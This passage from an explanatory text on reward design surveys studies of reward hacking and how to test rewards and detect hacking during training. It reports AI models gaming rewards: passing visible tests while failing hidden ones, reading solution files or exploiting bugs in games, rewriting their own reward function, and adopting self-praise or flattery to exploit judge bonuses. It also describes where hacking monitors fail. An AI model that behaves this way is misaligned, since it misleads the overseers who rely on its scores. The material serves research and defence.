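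Results differ when an honest solution exists. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' performance on tests they can see with their performance on hidden tests of the same requirements. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests, and even the most capable had a smaller gap. Some of this gap may reflect poor programming instead of exploitation, because a weak model can write code that works only for the visible cases without finding any loophole. *EvilGenie* (2025), another programming benchmark, found no significant trend in reward hacking over time across all developers, and a downward trend among Anthropic's reasoning models.

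These results fit together if models exploit a reward mainly when doing the task honestly is too hard for them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested this more directly by varying the difficulty of text-based games for five models. Most of them cheated more often as the games got harder. Telling the models to obey the rules reduced cheating but didn't stop it. If this explanation is right, a more capable model will cheat less on today's tasks but may start again when people give it harder ones.

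Experiments that train a model on the flawed reward also give conflicting results on the effect of model size. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited a flawed programming reward at a rate of 0.08, while models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three different families reached 0.45 to 0.50. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models hacked less, and that combining a better reward with a larger model worked better than either alone. The best combination, which used a 32-billion-parameter model, still had a hacking rate of 11.9 per cent.

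Many of these tests give models unusual opportunities to cheat. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such studies, concludes that models clearly can exploit their rewards and that the main uncertainty is whether they would do so under natural conditions. One 2024 experiment it covers trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in less than 1 per cent of cases, but further training against gaming didn't eliminate it.

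The programming results probably understate the risk for a hand-built composite reward. A correct program passes every test, so a model that can write one gains nothing by cheating. At the school, however, blowing fresh air at the wall sensor is a far easier way to lower the reading than ventilating the room. A more capable controller would be better at real ventilation, but it would also be more likely to find this trick, which would still earn more reward.

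## Testing a reward function before training

The easiest test of a reward function needs no agent. The designer invents a few runs, calculates the return of each by hand, and checks whether the people concerned would rank the runs in the same order. Extreme runs are the most useful because training pushes the agent towards extremes, while designers mostly think about ordinary conditions.

### Hand calculations

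The table shows this test applied to the school's formula, with its trust weights, assuming that the software clips each complement to between 0 and 1 and that a full day has 96 steps.

| Invented day | Readings | Return | What the result reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | c = 800, d = 2, e = 10 | 44.7 | The standard for comparison |
| Do nothing: the system is off on a mild day | c = 1360, d = 0, e = 0 | 49.4 | Switching the system off scores higher than running it |
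| Stop early: a fault ends the run after 20 steps | Ordinary until the fault | 9.3 | Causing a fault doesn't pay, but a justified shutdown doesn't either |
| All three sensors output zero | c = −420, d = 21, e = 0 | 48.0 | Dead sensors score higher than working ones |
| One term perfect, the other two at their worst | Air, temperature or power perfect | 28.8, 25.9 or 19.2 | No single term makes up for a bad day |
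| Temperature at its worst, the other two perfect | c = 0, d = 10, e = 0 | 48.0 | A classroom at 11 °C scores higher than an ordinary one |
| Carbon dioxide range halved to 800 ppm | The two fan speeds from earlier | Slower 30.3, faster 33.7 | The order of the fan speeds depends on the range |

The do-nothing result comes from the trust weights. With full trust in all three sensors, the ordinary day scores 0.59 per step and the switched-off system 0.575, which is probably the order the staff would choose. Lowering the carbon dioxide sensor's weight to 0.6 reverses that order. If the other trust weights stay as they are, the ordinary day scores higher only when that sensor's weight is above 0.88.

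To simulate dead sensors, the tester should set the raw sensor outputs to zero rather than c, d and e, because the two tests give different returns. Setting c, d and e to zero gives the highest possible return, 73.9. When the raw outputs are zero, the thermometer reads 0 °C, which is 21 degrees off target, so the temperature term drops to zero and the return is 48.0. Without clipping, the temperature term would be negative and the return only about 27, which would hide the gain from a dead carbon dioxide sensor. The tester should therefore set the outputs to zero one at a time before setting them all to zero together.

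With the original range of 1600 ppm, the slower fans score slightly higher, but the order reverses if the range falls below 1500 ppm, a change of about 6 per cent. Probably no one at the school could justify 1600 to within 6 per cent.

Developers of language-model agents have automated similar checks. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes software that generates practice tasks and scores a dummy submission on each. The software keeps a task only if its success thresholds are in the right order and the hardest one is better than the dummy's score. The dummy could still pass the easier thresholds, so a stricter do-nothing test would require it to fail them all.

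Another check is to score existing runs. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) recommends replaying an untrained model's runs through the reward's rules to see whether the rules reject legitimate behavior. Its own rules for travel, banking and office tasks did this in five tasks. They marked 71 successful training runs as violations, and 26 of those runs were legitimate. The school could score last year's records from the old thermostat and check that days with complaints about stuffy rooms score lower than days without.

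### Eight sanity checks

Knox and colleagues published eight checks for reward functions in a 2023 journal article. A reward function that fails any of the first five has a problem, while failing any of the last three is only a warning.

| Check | Question | The school's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of behaving instead of an outcome? | Not now, but a bonus for each minute of filter cleaning would |
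| Preference order | Would people rank two runs the other way round? | Yes, when the system is off on a mild day |
| Risk tolerance | How likely must success be before a gamble scores higher than a safe choice? | Two in three, in the example below |
| Learnable loophole | Does some undesirable behaviour raise the return? | Yes, blowing fresh air at the wall sensor |
| Missing attributes | Which outcomes does the reward ignore? | Noise, draughts and smoke |
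| Redundant attributes | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | Only if the school adds a term for a second carbon dioxide sensor |
| Trial-and-error design | Did somebody adjust the reward until agents performed well? | No, since nobody has trained a controller |
| Incomplete description | Are the reward, discount factor, step length and end conditions all in writing? | The discount factor and end conditions are missing |

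To check for a loophole, Knox and colleagues suggest removing the bad behaviour from a suspicious run, changing as little else as possible, and comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" applies the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and examines 10 of them closely, mostly through correspondence with the researchers who wrote them. Thirteen of the 19 clearly used shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking or steering straight ahead. In some situations, these behaviours are bad driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the 13 were among the 10 examined closely, and none of the eight separated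 the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping could change the best policy.

Knox and colleagues judged that all 10 rewards left out at least one important outcome, though they call this judgement highly subjective. Only one of the 10 papers fully described the reward, discount factor, step length and end conditions. All eight research teams that explained how they designed their rewards had used trial and error.

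### A crash or a parked car

Knox and colleagues used reward functions to compare two imaginary drives. In one, the car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions they could score gave a higher return to the drive that crashed.

One of the seven reward functions was for driving through a roundabout. At 5 metres per second, the car earned 4.9 points per step of a tenth of a second, or 612.5 points over 125 steps. It then crashed and lost 10 points for the collision and 1 for leaving its lane, for a return of 601.5. The collision penalty cancelled the reward from only about two-tenths of a second of driving. A parked car lost 0.1 points per step until time ran out, for a return of −50.

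Another of the seven divided the gap between the actual and desired speeds by 40 km/h and subtracted the result from 1. When the desired speed was 30 km/h, a parked car earned 0.25 per step, or 25 in total before the simulator ended the run. The drive with the crash earned 599, because it collected one point per step for 600 steps and lost one point for the crash.

These returns are estimates, because Knox and colleagues often had to assume a route length and speed, and they left out discounting even though nearly all the papers used it. One reward was for a racing game, which they say nobody should judge by the standards of real roads. The survey covers research papers up to 2020, so it isn't evidence about the rewards companies use in cars today. Still, in the roundabout example, no reasonable change of speed or distance would close the 650-point gap.

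### Indifference points

A reward can rank the parked car above the crash and still tolerate far too much risk. To measure this, a reviewer can take a safe choice and a gamble, and find the chance of success p at which they have the same expected return:

return of safe choice = p × return of success + (1 − p) × return of failure

Suppose a crash has a return of −5, staying parked 0 and arriving 10. Then

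0 = 10p − 5(1 − p), and therefore p = 1/3

Compared with leaving the car parked, training would favour any policy that arrives more than a third of the time. At exactly a third, where the two options score equally, the car completes one trip for every two crashes, or half a trip per crash. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, then for each collision the car drives 5 km on successful trips and 5 km on the trip that ends in the crash, a total of 10 km.

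By the same arithmetic, a stricter limit of one collision per 100,000 km requires a return of about −100,000 for a crash, if staying parked still has a return of 0 and arriving has a return of 10.

Knox and colleagues compared the published rewards with estimates for human drivers in the United States. None of the nine required safer driving than that of a drunk 16 to 17 year old. The strictest came from a simulation of driving in a crowd, with routes of about 40 metres, and its indifference point was 1.02 km per collision. By their estimate, drunk drivers of that age crash about 2,000 times less often. (Their appendix lists a return of −515.71 for the crash, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The full penalty gives about −2,342, and only that figure leads to 1.02 km.)

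The school can use the same method. Suppose an economy mode halves power use to 5 kW and usually keeps the air and temperature the same as on an ordinary day, but on some days the ventilation stalls and c stays at 1600. The reward per step is 0.516 on a good day and 0.366 on a bad one, compared with 0.466 for the ordinary mode. If p is the share of good days, the two modes earn the same average reward when 0.466 = 0.516p + 0.366(1 − p), which gives p = 2/3. Training would therefore favour the economy mode even if it left the pupils in very stale air almost one day in three. The staff may find it easier to judge whether that is acceptable than whether power should have a weight of 0.2.

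One objection to requiring rewards to pass this test is that it may prevent learning. A policy crashes often early in training, so if the penalty for crashing is very large, standing still may score higher than the current policy. The learning algorithm may then settle on standing still and never gather the experience it needs to improve.

Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start training from a reasonably good policy or use shaping that doesn't change which policies are best. They also point out that a penalty mild enough for a beginner becomes too small as the agent improves. The true reward should describe the task, so it shouldn't depend on how well the current agent drives. They suggest setting the true penalty first, starting training with a smaller one, and gradually raising it to the true value. This seems sensible, but they hadn't tried it and list experiments on learning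 from stricter rewards as future work.

### Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's

With more than a handful of runs, it helps to have a number for how well the reward's ranking agrees with a person's. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, call theirs the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A later study, described earlier, showed practitioners this score while they set the weights for Lunar Lander. The formula is

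(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs of runs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

The paper gives an example in which arriving has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A policy that arrives nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, while a person would probably rank it below. These four options form six pairs, and the two rankings agree on the other five, so the Kendall rank correlation coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

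The coefficient counts every pair equally, so the score can look fairly good despite a serious mistake. In that example it is 0.67, even though the one disagreement is about whether to accept a 10 per cent chance of a crash.

The score also depends on which runs the tester includes. Suppose the school's staff rank the faster fans first, the slower fans second and the switched-off system last. The reward ranks these three in the opposite order, so the coefficient is −1. The tester then adds five terrible days, which both rankings place below these three and in the same order. Now 25 of the 28 pairs agree, and the coefficient rises to 0.79 although the reward hasn't changed.

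Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing runs with clearly different behaviour, and they took theirs from partly trained agents with low, medium and high returns. To see how many runs a tester needs, they scored 54 reward functions for a small simulated task using samples of different sizes. Scores from 12 runs had an average correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200 runs, rising to 0.93 with 25 runs. This is encouraging because a person can rank 12 runs, but the test covered only one simple task.

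Potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if the task never ends and all runs start from the same distribution of states. At the school, shaping adds a different amount to a day that starts with fresh air than to one that starts with stale air, so comparing the two could change the coefficient.

In the paper's user study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for an agent that must find food and water on a four-by-four grid. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its success is measured by the number of steps it spends not hungry. Participants picked the better reward 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the reward functions and an expert's ranking of 12 runs. This rose to 93 per cent when they also saw the coefficient for each reward, and to 95 per cent when they saw a chart of the rankings as well. They also reported less mental effort.

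The "expert" in this study was the task's own measure of success, so the ranking contained no human errors. The two rewards in most pairs also differed a lot. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than 2 of the 200 steps without hunger, while those trained on the better reward averaged about 30 to 52. The study shows that the score helps people avoid a reward that fails badly when they have a reliable ranking. It doesn't show whether the score helps them choose between two plausible rewards, or how long it takes to get a good ranking from real people.

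Muslimani and colleagues have since trained reward models to maximise a smoothed version of the coefficient. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, these models captured different driving styles better than models trained with the standard method. A designer who does this should keep some ranked pairs out of training and use them for the test, because the reward has been fitted to the pairs used in training.

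### Distances between reward functions

Many researchers test a reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, explain how a bad reward can pass this test. Suppose people prefer state A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The trained agent goes to A, as people want, so the test doesn't reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state people like least.

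They propose comparing the reward with another reward function directly, without training an agent. Their distance is called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes any potential-based shaping by replacing the reward R for a step from state s to s′ with action a by

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is the average over randomly chosen states S and S′ and actions A. If somebody has added shaping to R, the amounts it adds inside and outside the brackets cancel. EPIC then takes a large sample of steps, calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards, and converts it to a distance:

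distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 if the adjusted rewards rise and fall together perfectly and 1 if they are exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance.

Gleave and colleagues found that EPIC gave similar results for a range of different samples, but it works best when the sample covers every realistic step. A sample that leaves some out can hide a serious disagreement. In the earlier example of two classrooms sharing a fan, the reward and the true value had a correlation of 0.995 across the seven situations in which the fan had spare capacity. Applying only the last formula to those situations gives a distance of about 0.05. Data from the old controller alone would not include the two situations in which the first room takes air from the second. Adding them lowers the correlation to 0.56 and raises the distance to 0.47.

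Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret, here the true return an agent loses by following the best policy for the wrong reward. The loss is at most

16 × K × (size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

K depends on how well the sample covers the steps that the best policies take. If one of those policies takes a step that never occurs in the sample, no value of K is large enough and the theorem guarantees nothing. Even with good coverage, the limit is loose because the factor 16/(1 − γ) is 1,600 when γ is 0.99.

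Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that this limit depends on the size of the reward, not on the range of returns that policies can achieve. If all policies earn similar returns, a loss that is small relative to the size of the reward may be the whole difference between the best and worst policies. Their own family of distances uses information about how the environment responds to actions. It removes shaping and other differences that don't affect expected returns, rescales both rewards to a standard size, and measures how far apart they are.

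A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst possible regret, measured as a share of the range of returns. Replacing one reward with the other therefore can't do much harm if the distance is small, but if it is large, the replacement does a lot of harm for some pair of policies.

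Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with actual regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. The estimates were less accurate for a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. Adding shaping to the true reward should have given a distance of 0, but the estimate was about 0.9 because random errors in the calculation add up instead of cancelling. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The order is right, so a designer could use such estimates to compare candidates, but a rule that rejects any reward with a distance above 0.5 would have rejected a perfect one.

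Both distances compare a reward with a correct one, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing rewards produced by different methods, since several that agree are more likely to be right. At the school, two engineers could write rewards independently, and a large distance between their rewards would show that at least one of them had made a mistake. A small distance would be weaker evidence, because both engineers might have relied on the same wall sensor.

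### Runs that nobody chose

All these tests use runs or steps that somebody selected. Training shifts behaviour towards whatever earns the most reward, so good test results may not hold for the behaviour it produces. Skalse and colleagues give this as the reason a test set can't show that a learned reward is safe to optimise.

Suppose one in 10,000 random runs exploits a flaw in the reward. A tester who examines 1,200 random runs has an 89 per cent chance of seeing no exploit. An agent that explores randomly for 100,000 runs will almost certainly come across one, and its learning algorithm will then make that behaviour more common.

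Designers can test a reward function before training by searching for high rewards themselves. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends this for the programs that check language models' answers during training. In its study of realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics, code and structured commands, searching for high scores produced wrong answers that earned high rewards because of the bugs. The paper advises fuzzing each checker (feeding it many automatically varied inputs) before training. It also suggests running a strict and a lenient version side by side and inspecting the answers on which they differ.

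For the school, a program could try thousands of combinations of vent positions, fan speeds and sensor faults in a simulated building, and show the staff those with the highest rewards. This search would probably have found the switched-off system and the dead sensors. But it can find only what the simulator can represent. If the simulator treats the air in a classroom as evenly mixed, pointing a vent at the wall sensor has no special effect in the simulation, and the staff won't discover that trick until a controller uses it in a real room.

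## Detecting reward hacking during and after training

If the school's controller learns to blow fresh air at the wall sensor, its total reward rises, just as it would if the classroom air had improved. The engineers can tell the two cases apart only if they record more than the total.

### What to record

The log should record each reward term separately at every step, along with the raw sensor reading behind it, because clipping can give a dead sensor and perfectly fresh air the same air term. It should also include every fan and vent setting, the length of the run, the reason it ended, and the weights and scaling ranges in use. Without a record of those ranges, someone may mistake a change in scaling for a change in the controller.

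The engineers also need a held-out measure. Complaints about stuffy rooms are free to collect, but they arrive late, and teachers may stop complaining if nothing happens. The random checks suggested earlier, in which the caretaker takes a hand-held meter to the desks, give faster and more precise information. The time of day should be random too, because a visit at a fixed hour might always coincide with a half-empty lesson.

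A held-out measure becomes less reliable if the engineers also use it to choose between controllers. Suppose they train 20 equally good controllers and keep the one with the lowest desk readings. If each controller's average has a random error of about 45 ppm, the winner will look roughly 80 ppm better than it is. The caretaker can avoid this by taking new readings after the engineers have chosen.

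### A constructed log

The table shows an invented log of the controller's first four weeks in a real classroom. Each figure is a weekly average, and both carbon dioxide columns give the excess over outdoor air.

| Week | Air term | Temperature term | Power term | Total | Wall sensor (ppm) | Desk meter (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.216 | 0.100 | 0.466 | 800 | 810 |
| 2 | 0.165 | 0.216 | 0.100 | 0.481 | 720 | 740 |
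| 3 | 0.210 | 0.216 | 0.096 | 0.522 | 480 | 790 |
| 4 | 0.255 | 0.216 | 0.094 | 0.565 | 240 | 860 |

The total reward rose by 0.099, all of it from the air term, which rose by 0.105 while the power term fell by 0.006. This alone doesn't show reward hacking, because a good controller in a stuffy classroom would also improve the air first. The warning sign is that the desk meter, which stayed within 20 ppm of the wall sensor for two weeks, read 620 ppm higher by the fourth week, and the air at the desks was worse than at the start. If the formula had included the desk readings, the total would have fallen from 0.464 to 0.449.

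The airflow calculation can help decide which instrument to trust. With 30 pupils in the room, the system would need to bring in almost 1,900 cubic metres of outdoor air an hour to hold c at 240. If a flow meter in the duct shows less than 600, the wall sensor's reading can't be right for the whole room.

The engineers still have several innocent explanations to rule out before they call this reward hacking.

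| Explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Chance | Compare the gap with the usual spread of the desk readings |
| The caretaker forgot to subtract the outdoor level | Look for a constant gap of about 420 ppm from the first week |
| The wall sensor's average includes hours when the room was empty | Compare only readings from the same minute |
| One of the instruments has drifted | Run both side by side in the same air |
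| The pupils have moved away from the sensor | Compare the seating plans |

If individual desk readings vary with a standard deviation of 100 ppm and the caretaker takes five a week, the weekly average has a standard error of about 45 ppm. The 20 ppm gap in the second week could easily be chance, but the 620 ppm gap in the fourth is far too large to be explained that way.

Drift is harder to rule out, because a slowly failing sensor could produce the same log under a good controller. The most informative test is to let the old thermostat run the room on randomly chosen days. If the gap stays near 600 ppm on those days, the controller isn't causing it. If the gap disappears, the engineers can lock the vent beside the sensor and let the controller run everything else. If locking the vent also closes the gap, the controller was using that vent to lower the reading.

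The low reading might still be a side effect, for instance if the controller opened that vent to warm a cold corner. The engineers don't need to find out, because the air term rewards the false reading either way, so training will reinforce whatever produces it.

### A separate forecast for each term

A log shows how much each term paid, but not which terms determine the controller's choices. In 2022, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, described a way to find out. Many learning algorithms train a forecast, called a Q-function, of the return the agent can expect if it takes a certain action now and then follows its current policy. Value decomposition trains one such forecast for each term. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so

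Q = w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + … + wₘQₘ

where each w is a term's weight. The algorithm uses the total Q to improve the policy, as before, and the designer can read the parts.

The researchers also measure each term's influence, which is how much the next adjustment to the agent's action would change if that term were removed. In a weighted sum, this depends only on how steeply the term's weighted forecast changes with the action, so a term can supply most of the return and have no influence. On an ordinary day at the school, temperature contributes 20.7 of the total return of 44.7, more than air or power. But if a slightly faster fan raises the air forecast by 0.9, lowers the power forecast by 0.6 and leaves the temperature forecast unchanged, air has 60 per cent of the influence on fan speed, power has 40 per cent and temperature has none.

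MacGlashan and colleagues used these tools to diagnose three faults in simulated tasks. In Lunar Lander, the forecast for the landing reward went flat near the end of the run and no longer matched the reward the agent received. The simulator gives this reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait, so the agent couldn't predict how soon the reward would come. Adding the time since the craft stopped moving to the observations improved the forecast.

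The second fault, also in Lunar Lander, was that the forecast of the crash term was sometimes positive, although the term itself never is. Forcing the forecast to stay negative made it easier to interpret but didn't improve the landings.

The third fault was in a task where a two-legged robot had to walk over obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling far outweighed the reward for moving forward, and the robot often stood still. The researchers started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training, and the robot made more progress early on. Knox and colleagues had suggested this kind of schedule for crash penalties in driving but had not tested it.

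Several forecasts are harder to learn than one. Across eight simulated tasks, a simple version of the method did clearly worse than the standard algorithm, though it did about as well after two changes to the learning procedure. The forecasts also apply only to the current policy, so they can't predict what the agent would do if it were retrained with a different weight.

None of the three faults was reward hacking. The forecast for the school's air term would learn from the same wall sensor that the term uses, so it would predict excellent air while the controller tampered with the sensor. But if the air term suddenly gained influence over one vent, the engineers would have a reason to inspect that vent.

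### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Another approach is to examine an agent's actions instead of its rewards. Pan and colleagues had seen some agents change their behaviour abruptly as their networks grew, so they built Polynomaly, a test for detectors of problematic policies. For each of five flawed rewards in their traffic and pandemic simulations, they collected between 10 and 23 trained policies. One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic by comparing its true reward with that of the others, and the team left out ambiguous cases. The detectors had no access to the true reward, only to a trusted policy, which was a small or medium-sized network with acceptable results.

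Each detector runs the new policy and pauses at regular intervals. In the situation that the new policy has reached, it calculates how likely each of the two policies is to take each action, and measures how far apart the probabilities are. One of the measures is a version of the Hellinger distance, which for a list of possible actions is

½ × the sum of (√p − √q)²

where p and q are the two policies' probabilities for an action. If the trusted policy picks the faster of two fan speeds half the time and the new one picks it nine times in ten, the distance is 0.11. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the policies never choose the same action. The detector then scores the whole run by the mean of these distances or by their range, the difference between the largest and the smallest.

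The table gives each detector's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is another measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
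|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6 | 74.6 | 57.1 |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of commuting time | 23 (7) | 52.7 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2 | 59.5 | 88.1 |

The scores range from 45 to 89 per cent, and every detector scores below 60 on at least one task. The samples are also small. In the first row, 7 problematic and 3 acceptable policies form 21 pairs. A score of 81.0 means the detector ranked 17 of those pairs correctly, and one more mistake would have lowered the score by almost five points.

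The range did much better than the mean in the pandemic task, perhaps because the problematic policies differed sharply from the trusted one on only a few days, which an average over 200 days would hide. But a designer would have to know in advance which detector suits a task, and Pan and colleagues could compare the detectors only because they knew the true reward.

A policy's distance from a trusted policy doesn't measure harm, because any improvement on the trusted policy also has to differ from it. Suppose one new controller ventilates the school better than the old one and chooses a different fan speed in 48 of the day's 96 steps. Another copies the old controller but switches the fans off for the last hour, which is 12 steps. If the controllers are deterministic, the mean Hellinger distance from the old controller is 0.5 for the better controller and 0.125 for the worse one. A detector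 that used this distance as its suspicion score would score the improvement four times as high as the fault.

The trusted policy may also be a poor guide in unfamiliar situations. If the new controller creates conditions that never arose under the old thermostat, nobody knows whether the thermostat would respond well to them.

Developers of language models often track a similar distance, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model in training and the starting model. Wang and colleagues, in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, object that it combines all changes into one number regardless of their direction. For example, a model can adopt a flattering tone with very little effect on the divergence.

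The survey also describes a more direct method, the evaluator stress test. It makes small, separate changes to an answer's format and content, and compares how much each affects the score. The school's engineers could similarly compare the effects of blowing air at the wall sensor and ventilating the room. In the earlier figures, a stream of air at the sensor raises the air term three times as much as real ventilation with 4 kW of extra power. If a controller's reward has risen mainly through such streams, the engineers should be suspicious even if its actions have hardly changed.

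### Dating the start of hacking

To judge whether a detector warns in time, researchers need to know when the hacking began. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) created training runs in which they could calculate this. In rubric-based training, one language model scores another's answers against a list of written criteria. Here, one judge gave the ordinary score, and a second added 0.5 whenever an answer had a feature the researchers had chosen, such as self-praise. The model in training received the total as its reward.

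Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering medical questions. For each kind, they tried four bonuses, one each for certain words, warm phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs.

The researchers dated the start of reward hacking using the average gap between the total and the ordinary score, and the share of top-scoring answers that contained the rewarded feature. They smoothed both signals over five steps and tried twelve pairs of thresholds, with gaps of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 and shares of 15, 20, 25 or 30 per cent. Each pair gave a candidate date, the first step at which both signals reached their thresholds. The researchers took the most common of the twelve candidates as the onset and used the earliest and latest to show how uncertain it was. In one run, the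 earliest and latest were 142 steps apart because the model adopted the format gradually.

This procedure shows when the shortcut spread, but neither signal shows whether the answers got worse. The total is the ordinary score plus the bonus, so a gap of 0.10 means only that a fifth of the answers earned the bonus. Tests after training suggest that the answers did sometimes get worse. On a separate test of instruction following, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a bonus and 23.7 after training with the bonus for self-praise. But the medical model that had learned to use certain words improved on medical questions, from 42.8 before training to 44.4, though it reached 47.4 when trained without the bonus.

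The detectors had access to the criteria, prompts, answers and total scores, but not the two parts of each total, and one of the simpler monitors had no scores. The best detector was a language-model agent that could choose which steps to read and run its own calculations. The fixed monitor was also a language model. It read three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately.

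| Task and rewarded feature | Onset (range) | Best agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, fixed format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Medical, certain words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | No alarm |
| Medical, warm phrases | 68 (68–79) | 75 | No alarm |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | No alarm |

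The best agent's errors add up to 120 steps over the six runs, and 82 of those come from the run with the gradual change. The fixed monitor never raised an alarm in the three medical runs, and a second version that was also given the total scores missed all three too. A friendly invitation to ask more questions looks normal in any single answer, and becomes suspicious only when somebody notices that it was rare early in training and now appears in almost every answer.

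General-purpose coding agents usually detected that something was wrong but often misidentified the step at which it began. One agent put the start of self-praise in the medical run at step 158 instead of step 460 because it mistook longer answers for the exploit. Two other agents gave estimates more than 100 steps too late for the run that rewarded certain words in instruction tasks.

These errors don't show how late an alarm would come during training, because all the detectors worked from complete logs. They could use data from step 600 to decide what had happened at step 480, while a monitor that runs during training has data only from earlier steps. The researchers also tested the detectors only on the six runs with hacking, not on the two without it, so the false-alarm rate is unknown, and a detector that raised an alarm on every run would have had no misses.

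The model tended to find a shortcut sooner if the rewarded feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones during the first 60 steps. This is based on only six runs, but it suggests watching such features first. At the school, an open vent near the sensor would be such a feature, because it often occurs alongside real ventilation.

Wang and colleagues also recommend a routine for auditing a run by hand. The auditor finds a possible shortcut, counts how often it occurs at widely spaced points in training, and then reads closely around the point where the count rises. One of their early test agents skipped the middle step, comparing only the beginning and end of a run, and dated the start of hacking to step 631 instead of 116. At the school, the engineers could count how often the vent beside the sensor is open wider than the others, first week by week and then day by day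 around the rise.

### Planting exploits in order to count them

Hacking is easier to count when the designers know every exploit in advance, so *Hack-Verifiable Environments* plants the exploits. It gives language models text-based games and a simulated file system that contains an opportunity to cheat. In single-player games, the exploit is either a file with the solution or a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, it is a file that either reveals the opponent's instructions or lets the model insert text into what the opponent reads. Software records each time a model uses an exploit, so nobody has to interpret the model's behaviour.

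The project tested twelve models on 21 games, with five runs of three games for each combination. It counted a run as hacked if the model used the exploit at least once. The average share of runs hacked was 34.8 per cent for bugs, 17.5 per cent for reading the opponent's instructions, 12.7 per cent for reading the solution and 3.8 per cent for inserting text. A model's rate for one exploit was a poor predictor of its rate for another. For example, GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but exploited bugs in 28 per cent of runs, and GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60 per cent of runs but inserted text in 5.7 per cent.

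An exact count can still include innocent behaviour. It counts a model that opens the solution file out of curiosity as a cheat, and the Wordle instructions, for example, don't forbid reading other files. Some exploits also didn't clearly help the models win. But in a separate experiment with ten games in a row, a model that used the exploit once almost always used it again, which is hard to explain as an accident.

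The method counts only planted exploits, so a low rate doesn't show that a model would ignore an exploit nobody knew about. It also requires a game with no bugs besides the planted ones.

Engineers could measure the false-alarm rate missing from the rubric study by planting exploits. The school's engineers could build two versions of a simulated classroom, one in which a vent lowers the sensor reading without freshening the room and one in which the vent has no such effect. They could then train controllers in both and count how often a detector raises an alarm in each. Even if the detector passed, the test would show only that it works on that kind of exploit.

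### False alarms and late alarms

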